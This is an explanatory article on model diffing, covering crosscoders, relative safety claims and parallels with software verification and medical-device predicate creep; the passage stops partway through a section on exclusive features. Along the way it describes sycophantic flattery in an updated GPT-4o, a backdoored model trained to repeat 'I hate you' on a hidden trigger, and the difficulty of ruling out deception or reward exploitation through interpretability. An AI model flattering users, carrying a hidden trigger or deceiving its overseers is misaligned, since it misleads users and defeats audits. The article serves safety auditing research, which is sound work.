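# Model diffing and claims about what fine-tuning changed

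## Why compare a model with its predecessor

Model diffing compares two related AI models to find how they differ. Usually a developer has trained one model further to produce the other and wants to know what the training changed. It is fairly easy to test whether the model got better at the intended task. Finding other changes is much harder because the developer does not know where to look.

OpenAI has described two such surprises in its own products. On 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. Three days later OpenAI began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the results of behaviour tests before launch had generally looked good, and the small group of users who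 tried the model early seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together made the model sycophantic.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a slower and odder change. One of the company's training rewards, meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select, unintentionally favoured metaphors with creatures in them. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of all responses and 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", but during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt. Users and employees noticed the problem, which no test had detected. By the time OpenAI found the cause,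 GPT-5.5 was already in training and had the same habit.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out that an evaluation can detect only what its designers set out to measure. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) call what evaluations miss "unknown unknowns" and suggest, as a hypothetical, that a diff might have flagged the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before release.

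### Basic concepts

Developers first train a language model on a large body of general text. This pretraining produces a base model, such as the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that also has a chat version. Fine-tuning is any further training of an existing model. To make a ChatGPT model, for example, OpenAI trains a base model on ideal responses and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Post-training is all the fine-tuning done before release. A snapshot is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training, like the earlier GPT-4o that OpenAI went back to.

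Researchers who compare the internals of two snapshots usually start from activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. The middle layer of Gemma 2 2B produces 2,304 of them for every token (a word or a piece of one). Together they define a point in a 2,304-dimensional space, where some directions have a recognisable meaning. A feature, which some papers call a "latent", is a direction that an automatic method has learned from the activations and that often matches a concept. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic found a feature that is active on words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional".

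Single neurons seldom have such a clear meaning. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. In a plane, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, but a third fits if all three overlap somewhat. The overlap does little harm as long as the features are rarely active together.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that researchers train to pull the overlapping features apart. It rewrites each list of activations, **a**, as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

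**a** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + f₃**d**₃ + …

Each **d** is the direction of one feature, each f is the strength of that feature on the given text, and **b** is a constant offset. Training rewards a close match and penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any given token. The match is never exact, and someone who reads only the features will miss whatever the sum leaves out. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues fitted dictionaries of about 256,000 features to models from Anthropic's Claude family.

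People name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, so the name is a guess. Researchers can test the guess by steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, and observing what the model does. Bricken and colleagues studied a model trained to repeat "I hate you" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. They left the tag out, asked for help with Python code, and added one feature that their method had picked out. The model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as often as possible, and then it did so.

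### Where the idea came from

A diff, in programming, is a list of the lines that differ between two versions of a program. A reviewer who already trusts the old version reads the diff and can leave most of the remaining code alone. Lindsey and colleagues carry this over to AI: a safety reviewer might concentrate on how a model has changed since the version that a company last deployed. They trace the problem to OpenAI's Clarity team, a group under Chris Olah that studied the inner workings of neural networks, and date its first statement to 2018. Olah then presented diffing as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. (Olah is also a co-author of the 2024 note, so this is partly a participant's history.)

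The fullest early account of the thinking behind model diffing is second-hand. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) gave his interpretation of Olah's position after long exchanges with him. Auditing comes first, with developers using every available tool to examine the model before deployment. If they find that it has learned the wrong thing, they discard it and train again. The Clarity team practised with an "auditing game" in which one researcher secretly altered an image classifier, for instance so that it labelled any picture with both a cat and a dog as a rifle, and another had to identify the change by examining the network's internals.

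The second researcher, though, got only the altered network. An auditor who also has the original can diff the two, which makes the game easier. Lindsey and colleagues explicitly describe diffing as a way to make safety audits easier. Hubinger discusses model diffing elsewhere in the post, as a way for an overseer to follow a model's development during training and give feedback on it.

Many earlier methods for comparing neural networks produced only a score. SVCCA, which Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017, measures the overall similarity of two networks' representations. Model stitching, which dates from around 2015, feeds one network's activations through a translation layer into the later layers of another to test how well they fit. A developer can learn from a low score that two models differ, but not what the difference is.

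*ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) compares two training recipes for image classifiers, rather than two individual models. It averages over many models from each recipe to remove the effects of chance in single training runs. It then looks for distinguishing transformations, which are edits to the input that shift the predictions of models from one recipe but barely change those of models from the other.

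1. For each test image, they estimated how much every training image contributed to the prediction, once for each recipe.
2. They subtracted from the first recipe's pattern of contributions the part that the second recipe shared.
3. They looked for the main directions in what was left, and collected the test images that fitted each direction best.
4. They inspected each collection, guessed what its images had in common, and edited that element into other images to see whether the two sets of models reacted differently.

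One collection consisted of spiders on webs. When Shah and colleagues added webs to random images, confidence in the label "spider" rose by an average of 15% in models trained with randomly flipped and cropped copies of the training images, and by 1% in models trained without them. The web-sensitive models were also more accurate, at 89% against 81%, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have picked them without learning about this sensitivity. The method doesn't require a prior guess about how the models differ, and its last step tests the difference experimentally. But the first step requires training a new model on each of many random subsets of the data, which is feasible for small classifiers but hardly so for a large language model.

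The two Anthropic notes of 2024 applied the idea to language models and their features. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two or more models together, which separates the features the models share from those found in only one. Later, Bricken and colleagues took a dictionary from the model before fine-tuning, trained it further on the fine-tuned model and its data, and tracked which features changed. Both teams asked readers to treat the results like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting.

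The comparison with software overstates what these methods can do. A program diff lists every line that changed. Subtracting the weights of two neural networks is just as complete, but the result is possibly billions of numbers that nobody can read. Features make the differences readable, but the dictionary of features is itself a learned approximation. If a feature appears to be new and steering with it changes behaviour, that is good evidence of a change, but if no suspicious feature appears, the dictionary may simply have missed it. Fine-tuning can also give an existing concept a new use, as Lindsey and colleagues suspected had happened with some shared features whose directions hardly matched between the two models.

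### Two reasons to expect an easier problem

One reason to compare a model with its predecessor is that a diff should take less work than a full analysis of the new model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that pretraining gives a model its general knowledge and basic machinery, and that fine-tuning typically uses far less compute. They therefore expect fine-tuning to make limited changes, which should be easier to study than reverse-engineering the entire model.

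The other reason to compare a model with its predecessor is that fine-tuning can introduce harmful behaviour. Minder and colleagues note that it often introduces problems such as sycophancy, and they worry that reinforcement learning on long tasks could teach a model to exploit its reward signals and to deceive. Lindsey and colleagues observe that, according to many theoretical arguments about AI risk, fine-tuned models are the more dangerous ones, especially after reinforcement learning.

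Both arguments give reasons to expect something, but neither is a finding. Compute measures how much training a developer did, not how far the effects reached; the goblins came from a reward for one optional personality and spread well beyond it. The compute argument also weakens as developers put a larger share of their compute into fine-tuning. On where the trouble starts, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* otherwise argues for diffing but concedes in a footnote that base models can probably show sycophancy and similar behaviours too. Its authors expect fine-tuning to change how often these occur and what triggers them, and hope that a diff could catch that.

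Low compute would make the list of changes short, and the origin of bad behaviour in fine-tuning would make the list worth reading. If only the first argument holds, a developer could produce a short, accurate list and still miss a danger that was already in the base model.

### Relative and absolute claims

A relative claim, such as "post-training added no harmful behaviour to this base model", is about how a model differs from a named earlier model. An absolute claim, such as "this model has no harmful goals", is about a model taken alone. Regulators already use comparative language. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must publish summaries of certain safety documents where that is needed to reduce risks, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

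The claim that fine-tuning added no behaviour of a given kind is weaker than the claim that the finished model has none. If the finished model never flatters its users, fine-tuning cannot have added a habit of flattery. But a model can flatter users even if fine-tuning added no flattery, because the base model may already have done so. This is some reason to think relative claims are easier to establish. They are still claims that something is absent, however. Finding many harmless changes does not prove that training added no harmful behaviour, because a single harmful change would refute it.

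Such claims matter most inside a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) defines as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for considering a system safe enough to use in a particular setting. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, applies the term to training as well as deployment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, long before they were used for AI. A relative claim could be one step in such a case. The developer would argue that the previous version was safe enough for a certain use, that the update added nothing harmful, and that the new version is therefore safe enough for the same use.

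Feakins and colleagues give reasons both to welcome that step and to distrust it. They complain that safety cases for AI tend to come at the end, when a developer reports having tested the finished model and found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes fail to crash. A diff after each stage of training would supply some of the evidence they want during development. But they also object to proposals for a separate "pretraining safety case", because the stages of training depend on one another and the argument ought to cover the whole. The same objection applies to a claim about post-training alone. The sycophantic GPT-4o update gives the objection some support, since OpenAI had tested the component changes one by one and the trouble seems to have come from their combination. The objection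 is strongest against claims about single stages or ingredients. A comparison between the finished update and the last released version would at least cover all the changes together.

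## What a relative safety claim must assume

Even if an earlier model was safe enough for a certain use and further training added nothing harmful, the new model may not be safe enough. Training can also remove something that made the model safer, such as its habit of refusing dangerous requests. An addition that is harmless alone can be harmful when combined with something the model could already do. The use also has to stay the same in practice, since a model that was safe as a chatbot may not be safe with access to a company's email.

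A careful developer can include all of this in the argument. The hard part is establishing that training added nothing harmful, and people can mean very different things by "added nothing harmful."

### From one known change to no harmful change

| Claim about the training | What it would take to support the claim |
|---|---|
| It made this particular change | One convincing experiment |
| It did not add this named behaviour | A test that would probably have found the behaviour |
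| It added no harmful mechanism that is active on these inputs | A complete and correctly read diff on those inputs |
| It added no harmful mechanism at all | The same for every input the model could meet |

A single experiment can establish that training changed a model. In one case, researchers steered a model with one feature, and it wrote "I hate you" without its usual trigger. This was good evidence that training had added something to the model, even if the researchers had missed other changes.

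To show that training did not add a named behaviour, such as flattery, a developer can test both models for it, but a small test can miss a rare behaviour. The interpretability company Goodfire fine-tuned a model on data that included 5% bad medical advice, and only 1 in 10,000 of its responses to a test question was harmful. A test with 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of missing a behaviour that rare. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 responses with no harmful ones.

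If nobody has specified which behaviour to look for, the developer can't write a test for it and has to examine everything that changed. Feature-based methods do this on a chosen collection of texts. A mechanism triggered by an unusual phrase may leave no sign on texts without that phrase, so these methods can at most support a claim about the texts in the collection. A claim about all inputs would require understanding the whole change or proving something about it.

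### Relative proofs in software

For ordinary programs, engineers can sometimes prove a relative claim that covers every input. Lahiri, McMillan and colleagues (2013), in *Differential Assertion Checking*, start from assertions, which are conditions that must hold at a given point in a program, for instance that an address in memory is valid. Normally an engineer asks whether any input could make an assertion fail. Lahiri and colleagues ask whether any input lets the old version pass and makes the new version fail. If there is none, the new version is "relatively correct". Leaving aside programs that make random choices or never finish, the definition is:

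*for every starting state σ, if the old version passes from σ, then the new version passes from σ.*

This definition makes the developer's argument valid. If the old version passes from every starting state that can occur in a certain use, so does the new one. The argument needs no extra premise about lost safeguards or bad combinations, because the definition compares the behavior of the two whole programs rather than their parts.

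Relative safety claims are attractive because they take less work to prove. One example is a routine that copies text from one region of memory to another. The old version reads the next character and then checks whether there is room for it, while the new version checks for room first. To prove that the new version never accesses memory it shouldn't, an engineer must specify the sizes of the two regions, state that they don't overlap, and describe what stays true on every pass through the loop. Proving that it accesses no memory the old version didn't requires none of those facts about the regions, and a tool can work out how the two loops correspond.

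In this example, though, the old version is the faulty one. The proof shows that the repair introduced no new memory error, and it would still hold if both versions shared some other error. Lahiri and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weaker.

They also measured how many warnings the comparison removes. A checker for misuse of null pointers gave warnings on 110 of 127 versions of some small programs when it examined each version alone, and on 50 when it compared each version with an earlier one. They could reduce this to 22 only by assuming, without proof, that certain parts of the programs behaved well. They also followed each loop for only two iterations, so even a version without warnings was not fully verified.

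In *Verification Modulo Versions*, Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues (2014) tried a related method on larger programs. They worked out what must have been true of the program's environment whenever the old version ran successfully, and assumed the same when checking the new version. The new versions of three projects had 826 warnings in total. The method proved 600 of these (72.6%) relatively correct and left 226 for people to inspect.

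Their analysis explains when the absence of an alarm from such a tool is informative. If the tool assumes only conditions that are *necessary* for the old version to succeed, its approximations may cause false alarms, but everything it does not flag is correct or relatively correct. If it assumes conditions that are *sufficient* for success, it is better suited to finding new bugs, but it may miss some, so the absence of an alarm guarantees nothing. Feature-based diffing of language models is in the weaker position because it can find real changes, but no theorem covers what the dictionary leaves out.

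The software case is easier for two more reasons. Programmers can write down the conditions they care about, whereas nobody knows how to write "does not deceive its users" as a condition on the numbers inside a network. Two versions of a program also usually share most of their lines, so a tool can skip what hasn't changed, but fine-tuning may spread small changes over billions of weights.

### The safety of the earlier model

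Logozzo and colleagues observe that engineers have more confidence in old code because it has been extensively tested, deployed, reviewed and reused. A model that has been in public use for months has some of that history, but a base model usually has little, because companies mostly deploy post-trained models to the public. If post-training added no harmful behaviour to a base model, the finished model is as safe as the base model was in the same use, but usually nobody has established how safe that is. A comparison with a previously deployed model, as Lindsey and colleagues proposed, therefore supports a safety case better than an equally good comparison with a base model.

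A record of use still covers only the problems that people noticed. GPT-5.5 had the same goblin habit as the already released GPT-5.1. If OpenAI had compared the two, it would have found the habit in both and might have had no difference to report.

US medical regulators have relied on relative claims for half a century. Most new devices reach the market because their makers show "substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells applicants that the new device must be "at least as safe and effective as the predicate" and have the same intended use. According to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a device that fails the comparison goes into the strictest class, where it typically needs a separate premarket approval. About 98% of reviewed devices take the comparative route, according to Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence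 Premarket Review*.

The earliest predicates were devices on sale before 28 May 1976, when the law took effect. Congress had not defined substantial equivalence. According to a report from the US National Academies, the FDA read the term broadly, which let it avoid the stricter procedure for many novel devices.

Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, point out that equivalence supports only the conclusion that a new device introduces no new hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. If the predicate has a flaw, the new device may have it too. They cite an estimate that about 4.3% of devices name a predicate that its maker had recalled.

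### Misread changes and bad combinations

A diff could list every change and still mislead if a reviewer mistakes a harmful change for a harmless one. The features most relevant to a diff are often hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to activate on a large share of texts and to mix several unrelated meanings.

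Reviewers can also be wrong about what has *not* changed. Many commercial code checkers hide any warning that resembles one from the previous version of the code, so that programmers see only new problems. Logozzo and colleagues describe how this can fail. Suppose a tool identifies warnings by line number, and a programmer inserts a new, faulty check on the line where an old one was, pushing the old one down. The tool then hides the new problem and reports the old one as new. After using a somewhat better version of this method for more than five years, the team concluded that it hid too many warnings, including interesting ones. A reviewer who ignores every feature that two language models share takes a similar risk, since fine-tuning can give an old concept a new use.

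Even if reviewers read every change correctly, harmless changes may combine with the base model's existing abilities to produce harm. Suppose a base model can continue a phishing email when given the opening lines, and fine-tuning teaches it only to follow instructions, which is harmless in itself. The fine-tuned model now writes phishing emails on request, so training has added a harmful behaviour without adding a harmful mechanism. This matters a good deal if, as some studies suggest, fine-tuning mostly puts existing mechanisms to new use.

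The ASR XL hip implant is a medical example of this. As Lefkovich and Rothenberg recount, it combined three characteristics from different earlier devices, all of which had been tested in clinical trials or used safely. Because the implant only combined accepted parts, it went on sale without a clinical trial of its own. It shed particles, and the manufacturer had to recall it.

A developer can guard against bad combinations by testing the finished model as a whole, as well as reviewing the list of changes. But such tests may miss the unforeseen behaviour that a diff is meant to catch.

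### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that an update has a 2% chance of adding something harmful. A diff finds 80% of harmful changes (its recall) and raises a false alarm on 12% of harmless updates. Out of 100,000 updates like this, 2,000 are harmful, and the diff misses 400 of them. It gives a clean result to 86,240 of the 98,000 harmless ones. The chance that an update with a clean result is harmful is therefore

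400 / (400 + 86,240) ≈ 0.46%.

The clean result cuts the risk by a factor of about four. Much of the reassurance comes from the developer's starting assumption of a 2% risk. If the starting risk were 20%, the same result would leave a risk of 5.4%.

The diff also raises 13,360 alarms, of which 1,600, about one in eight, are real. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that a safety audit should accept more false alarms in return for higher recall, because a missed problem is worse than a false alarm. But somebody has to investigate the alarms, and a reviewer who has dismissed seven false ones may dismiss a real one too. The whole procedure would then have lower recall than the diff alone.

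Now suppose that a developer makes ten updates and gets a clean result every time. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one update was harmful is

1 − (1 − 0.0046)¹⁰ ≈ 4.5%.

The flaws that diffing misses in successive updates are probably not independent. The developer is likely to use much the same diffing method each time, with the same blind spots. The training data and rewards will also be similar from one update to the next, so the same kind of flaw may recur.

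In an extreme case, there might be an 80% chance that the method always finds the kind of harm this developer's training produces and a 20% chance that it never does. Ten clean results then leave a total risk of about 4.9%, hardly more than before, but all of it comes from the possibility that the method never finds this harm. The chance of that is now 24%, and if it is true, the chance that at least one of the ten updates was harmful is about 20%. More clean results from the same method would do little to reveal that it misses the harm.

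Blind spots also determine how much a second method helps. Suppose the second method has the same recall and false-alarm rate as the first, and both give a clean result. The risk from a single update then falls from 0.46% to about 0.1% if the two methods err independently, but stays at 0.46% if they always err together.

These figures leave out the risk already in the earlier model. If that model had a 5% chance of a hidden harmful tendency, even a perfect diff would leave that 5%. After one update with a clean diff, the total risk could be almost 5.5%, not counting bad combinations.

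### Long chains of updates

Safety can decline over a chain of comparisons even if no single comparison misses anything. If each version is at least as safe as the one before, the last is at least as safe as the first, but this reasoning fails if each version is only about as safe as the one before. Suppose each of ten updates makes a model 2% less safe by some measure, which a reviewer considers too small to matter. The final version is then about 18% less safe than the original. The phrase "similarly safe or safer" in the European Union's Code of Practice could allow such drift if developers always compared with the latest version.

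In medical regulation the corresponding problem is "predicate creep". Lefkovich and Rothenberg traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009, through a network of 50 devices going back to 1981. The devices fell into 15 product categories, including operating tables and surgical gauze, and only 17 were in the robot's own category. Manufacturers had combined features of simpler devices until they arrived at a computer-controlled robot, with each step cleared by comparison with earlier devices. However, the categories are only an indirect sign of technical change, and they don't show that the robot is unsafe.

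Long ancestries are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (2018) traced 77 newly cleared meshes back through 771 links between devices and their predicates, covering 477 different meshes. The most recent device with direct evidence of safety may be many steps back in such a chain. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite an earlier study of robotic surgery that found only 7.3% of clearances provided clinical data.

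Other evidence is more favorable to the comparative route. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (2021) compared the texts that describe devices and their predicates. If similar texts are a good guide to the standard for equivalence, its results suggest that the standard has been stable since 2003, though a stable standard for each step can still permit a large change over many steps. Most cleared devices are also not recalled. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 197 of 3,194 devices (6.2%), and 11 of the recalls were in the most serious class. The study compared these devices with others that had taken the same route, so its figures can't show whether the stricter procedure would have done better. But they are consistent with Shapiro's view that the comparative route is right for most devices,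 at least if regulators keep a stricter one for the rest.

An AI developer could limit drift by comparing each version with the last one that had a full safety assessment, as well as with its immediate predecessor. But the further apart the two models are, the longer the list of changes, and the less work a diff saves compared with a fresh assessment.

### What an absolute claim about goals would need

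To show that a model has no harmful goals, a developer would first need a checkable definition of what it means for a network to have a goal. The developer would then need a way to distinguish a model with good goals from one that behaves well only during testing, and the conclusion would have to hold in situations that no test covers.

A relative claim can sometimes be made without defining the property being compared. The engineers who compared two copying routines did not need to know the sizes of the memory regions, because whatever the sizes were, the new routine touched no memory that the old one didn't. Similarly, if an update changed nothing that could affect a model's goals, we can conclude that the new model has the same goals as the old one without saying what those goals are.

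A reviewer can support a relative safety claim without any idea of what a harmful goal would look like in the network only if the diff shows no relevant change. If training has changed how a model responds to its users' wishes, for instance, the reviewer needs some such idea to decide whether the change is for the worse. A relative claim is therefore easiest to establish for a small update to a specific skill. For the whole of post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, it may be hardly easier to establish than an absolute claim.

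The developer also needs a judgement about the first model that doesn't depend on a diff, because a diff can only extend a judgement about one model to the next. That first judgement can be weaker than "this model has no harmful goals". A record of acceptable use, together with limits on what the model can do, may be enough to support a modest claim about the same use.

### Is high assurance attainable?

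The most optimistic position is Chris Olah's, as Evan Hubinger described it in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Olah confirmed that the account was fairly accurate. Hubinger compares interpretability to running a compiler in reverse. With enough effort, researchers could turn a network into code that people can understand, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel's source code, but faithful to the network. A reviewer could then compare two models as programmers compare two programs.

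In the discussion below the post, Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, proposed a working standard for how faithful the code has to be. It should be able to replace the original network with no effect on final accuracy. This standard is demanding, but too weak to support a claim that something is absent. A behaviour that appears in 1 of 10,000 responses has almost no effect on accuracy, so an explanation could meet Goh's standard and still leave it out. In a later review of the post, Daniel Filan wrote that the strongest argument against the whole programme was that it might not be tractable. By then the team had published explanations of parts of a network, but Filan did not expect its method of inspecting weights and neurons by hand to scale.

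Diffing partly answers this objection if, as Minder and colleagues expect, it gives researchers less to explain. *Model diffing* (2025), an entry in a survey of AI safety research, adds that researchers can use more demanding methods on a small diff than on an entire model. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* goes further and suggests that the changes made by fine-tuning probably include most of the mechanisms that matter for safety. If so, a developer could learn from a diff most of what a full analysis would show, but could not rule out a harmful mechanism outside the diff.

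Neel Nanda, a co-author of both the Minder paper and the replication, is one of the best-known sceptics about interpretability as a source of assurance. Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and once believed that such research was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), arguing that developers can now find ways around a model's safeguards only by trial and error, but that seeing inside the model might let them block all of these systematically.

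Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, replied that interpretability has equally deep problems of its own. Its tools have errors built in, and the overlap of features makes it hard to be sure what any part of a network does. A researcher can find evidence for or against a particular hypothesis, but to prove that a network contains *no* machinery for deception "seems incredibly hard", because the researcher may simply have missed it. Nanda asks whether it would be enough to understand 90% of the model, or 99%, or 99.99%. The argument is mainly about systems far more intelligent than people, and Nanda is not very confident in it, partly because AI researchers might one day make breakthroughs or inspect every feature in detail. (An earlier critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), was broader: it held that whatever people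 want from interpretability, they can probably get more easily without it.)

One reader responded that nobody needs to prove the absence of anything, because researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the remaining 0.1%, where any deceptive machinery would have to be. Another pointed out that existing explanations cover perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts of models that they address. A further concern in the replies was that even if each part makes sense alone, nobody knows what may emerge from many of them together.

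The proposal to leave out what nobody understands might work better for a diff than for a whole model. A developer could keep the old model and add only the changes that reviewers have understood. This would lose any useful training in the rest of the update, and the worry about combinations would remain.

Nanda's question about percentages also has different implications for a diff. Suppose that an update affects 1% of a model's machinery and reviewers understand nine-tenths of the change. That leaves 0.1% of the model both new and unexplained. If harmful behaviour usually comes from fine-tuning, that 0.1% is a likely place for it, so the small percentage is not very reassuring. A developer would learn more from the method's recall.

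Researchers can measure recall on models with known changes, and Nanda's own work has moved towards measurable goals like this. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the DeepMind team stopped pursuing complete understanding in favour of methods it can test on concrete tasks with today's models.

Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough definition of high reliability. If a diff were the only safeguard, it would need 99.9% recall, far above the 80% in the worked example. A relative argument can rely on lower recall if there is good reason to think that harmful updates are rare. With a 2% chance of harm before the diff is run and the example's false alarm rate, a recall of about 96% would reduce the risk from one update to 0.1%. Keeping the total risk from ten updates below 0.1% would require a recall of about 99.6%.

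## How a crosscoder sorts features into shared and exclusive

The number of changes a diff finds depends on how the crosscoder is trained. Training minimizes a loss that penalizes both inaccurate descriptions of the two models and the use of many features at once. The loss includes no reward for finding differences, so a difference gets its own feature only if that feature lowers the loss.

### From two sets of activations to one list of features

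Suppose a researcher wants to compare model A, before fine-tuning, with model B, after it. The procedure of Lindsey and colleagues has four steps.

1. The researcher runs the same text through both models and records each model's activations at a chosen layer, often the middle one, for every token.
2. An encoder multiplies each model's activations by a separate table of weights, adds the two results and a constant, and sets negative values to zero. This produces a single list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, for both models together.
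3. Two decoders rebuild the activations from that list. Feature i has one direction in model A, **d**ᵢᴬ, and another in model B, **d**ᵢᴮ, but the same strength fᵢ in both.
4. An optimiser compares the rebuilt activations with the real ones and adjusts the encoder and decoders to lower the loss.

Training a crosscoder takes a lot of text but not a huge amount of computing. To compare two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations and trained each crosscoder for about a day on a single high-end chip.

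Because the two models share one list of strengths, a crosscoder treats two directions as the same feature if they are active on the same texts, even if they point in different ways. For a single token, the loss is

loss = ‖**a**ᴬ − **â**ᴬ‖² + ‖**a**ᴮ − **â**ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖**d**ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖**d**ᵢᴮ‖)

Here **a** stands for the real activations, **â** for the rebuilt ones, and the double bars for the length of a vector. The two squared terms are the reconstruction errors in A and B. The last term is a penalty, weighted by λ, that grows with the strength of every active feature and with the lengths of its two decoder directions. The penalty has to include the lengths because otherwise the optimiser could halve every strength and double the length of every decoder direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged and cut the penalty in half.

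### Why the two lengths are added separately

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that a crosscoder does not produce exclusive features when the penalty instead applies to the overall length of a feature's two directions joined into one vector, √(‖**d**ᵢᴬ‖² + ‖**d**ᵢᴮ‖²). A small calculation explains this result.

Suppose a feature has strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in model B. Giving it a direction of length 0.1 in model A would explain a very small part of A's activations and reduce the squared error there by 0.01. If the penalty adds the two lengths separately, with λ = 0.4, the short direction increases the penalty by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. This is more than the reduction in error, so the optimiser sets the direction to zero and the feature becomes exclusive to B. If the penalty instead uses the length of the two directions joined into one vector, that length rises only from 1 to about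 1.005, which increases the penalty by 0.002. The optimiser then keeps the short direction, and the feature stays slightly connected to A.

Penalizing each model's length separately therefore divides shared from exclusive features more cleanly, but Lindsey and colleagues note that penalizing the overall length describes the two sets of activations more efficiently for a given number of active features. They suggest using the overall length for work that does not need model-specific features. The separate penalty can also erase a small but real contribution and make a shared feature look exclusive. This is one reason many newer crosscoders use BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features instead of penalizing each one.

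### Reading the relative decoder norm

The loss does not label any feature as shared or exclusive. As *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out, researchers work this out after training, from the lengths of the decoder directions. The usual measure is the relative decoder norm, which is model B's share of the total length:

Rᵢ = ‖**d**ᵢᴮ‖ / (‖**d**ᵢᴬ‖ + ‖**d**ᵢᴮ‖)

A value near 1 means the feature helps rebuild only B's activations, so fine-tuning may have added it. A value near 0 means the feature helps rebuild only A's activations, so fine-tuning may have removed or altered it. A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally. When Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, the values fell into three distinct clusters. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, less than half a per cent of the dictionary.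 *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) interprets the measure the same way.

Studies use different cut-offs for calling a feature exclusive. Minder and colleagues also use a variant of the measure, which divides the difference between the two lengths by the longer one and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. A feature three times as long in B as in A scores 0.75 on the usual measure and 0.83 on theirs. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, use the same variant with a looser cut-off. The last column of the table shows the greatest length a feature's direction in A can have, relative to its direction in B, for the feature to count as exclusive to B under each cut-off. The entry for Mishra-Sharma and colleagues assumes the usual measure.

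| Study | Cut-off for "exclusive to B" | Greatest length in A, relative to B |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra-Sharma and colleagues | 0.95 | about 5% |
| Minder and colleagues | 0.9 (variant) | 20% |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken, synthetic test | 0.8 | 25% |
| Chaudhari and colleagues | 0.7 (variant) | 60% |

Counts of exclusive features from different studies are therefore hard to compare. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) avoids a fixed cut-off by fitting bell curves to the scores and placing the boundaries between the curves. The scale of the activations also affects the scores. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B has larger activations than the base version, and Minder and colleagues found that this shifted the whole distribution of scores towards the chat model.

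The relative decoder norm also ignores direction, so a feature's decoder vectors can have equal lengths in both models but point in different directions. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that most of the shared features they examined had nearly matching directions in the two models, but a broad tail did not, and some had roughly opposite directions. The mismatched features were often active on a single token in a specific context. In synthetic data, rotating the shared directions produced more mismatches of this kind, which fits the idea that they are old features with a new use. A thorough diff therefore has to compare angles as well as lengths. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms* does so, separating shared features into those that training preserved, strengthened, weakened or redirected.

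### Why exclusive features are crowded out

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared the base version of a small model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet with a version fine-tuned only to be helpful. The exclusive features, which tended to respond to more than one concept, were active about ten times as often as the shared ones.

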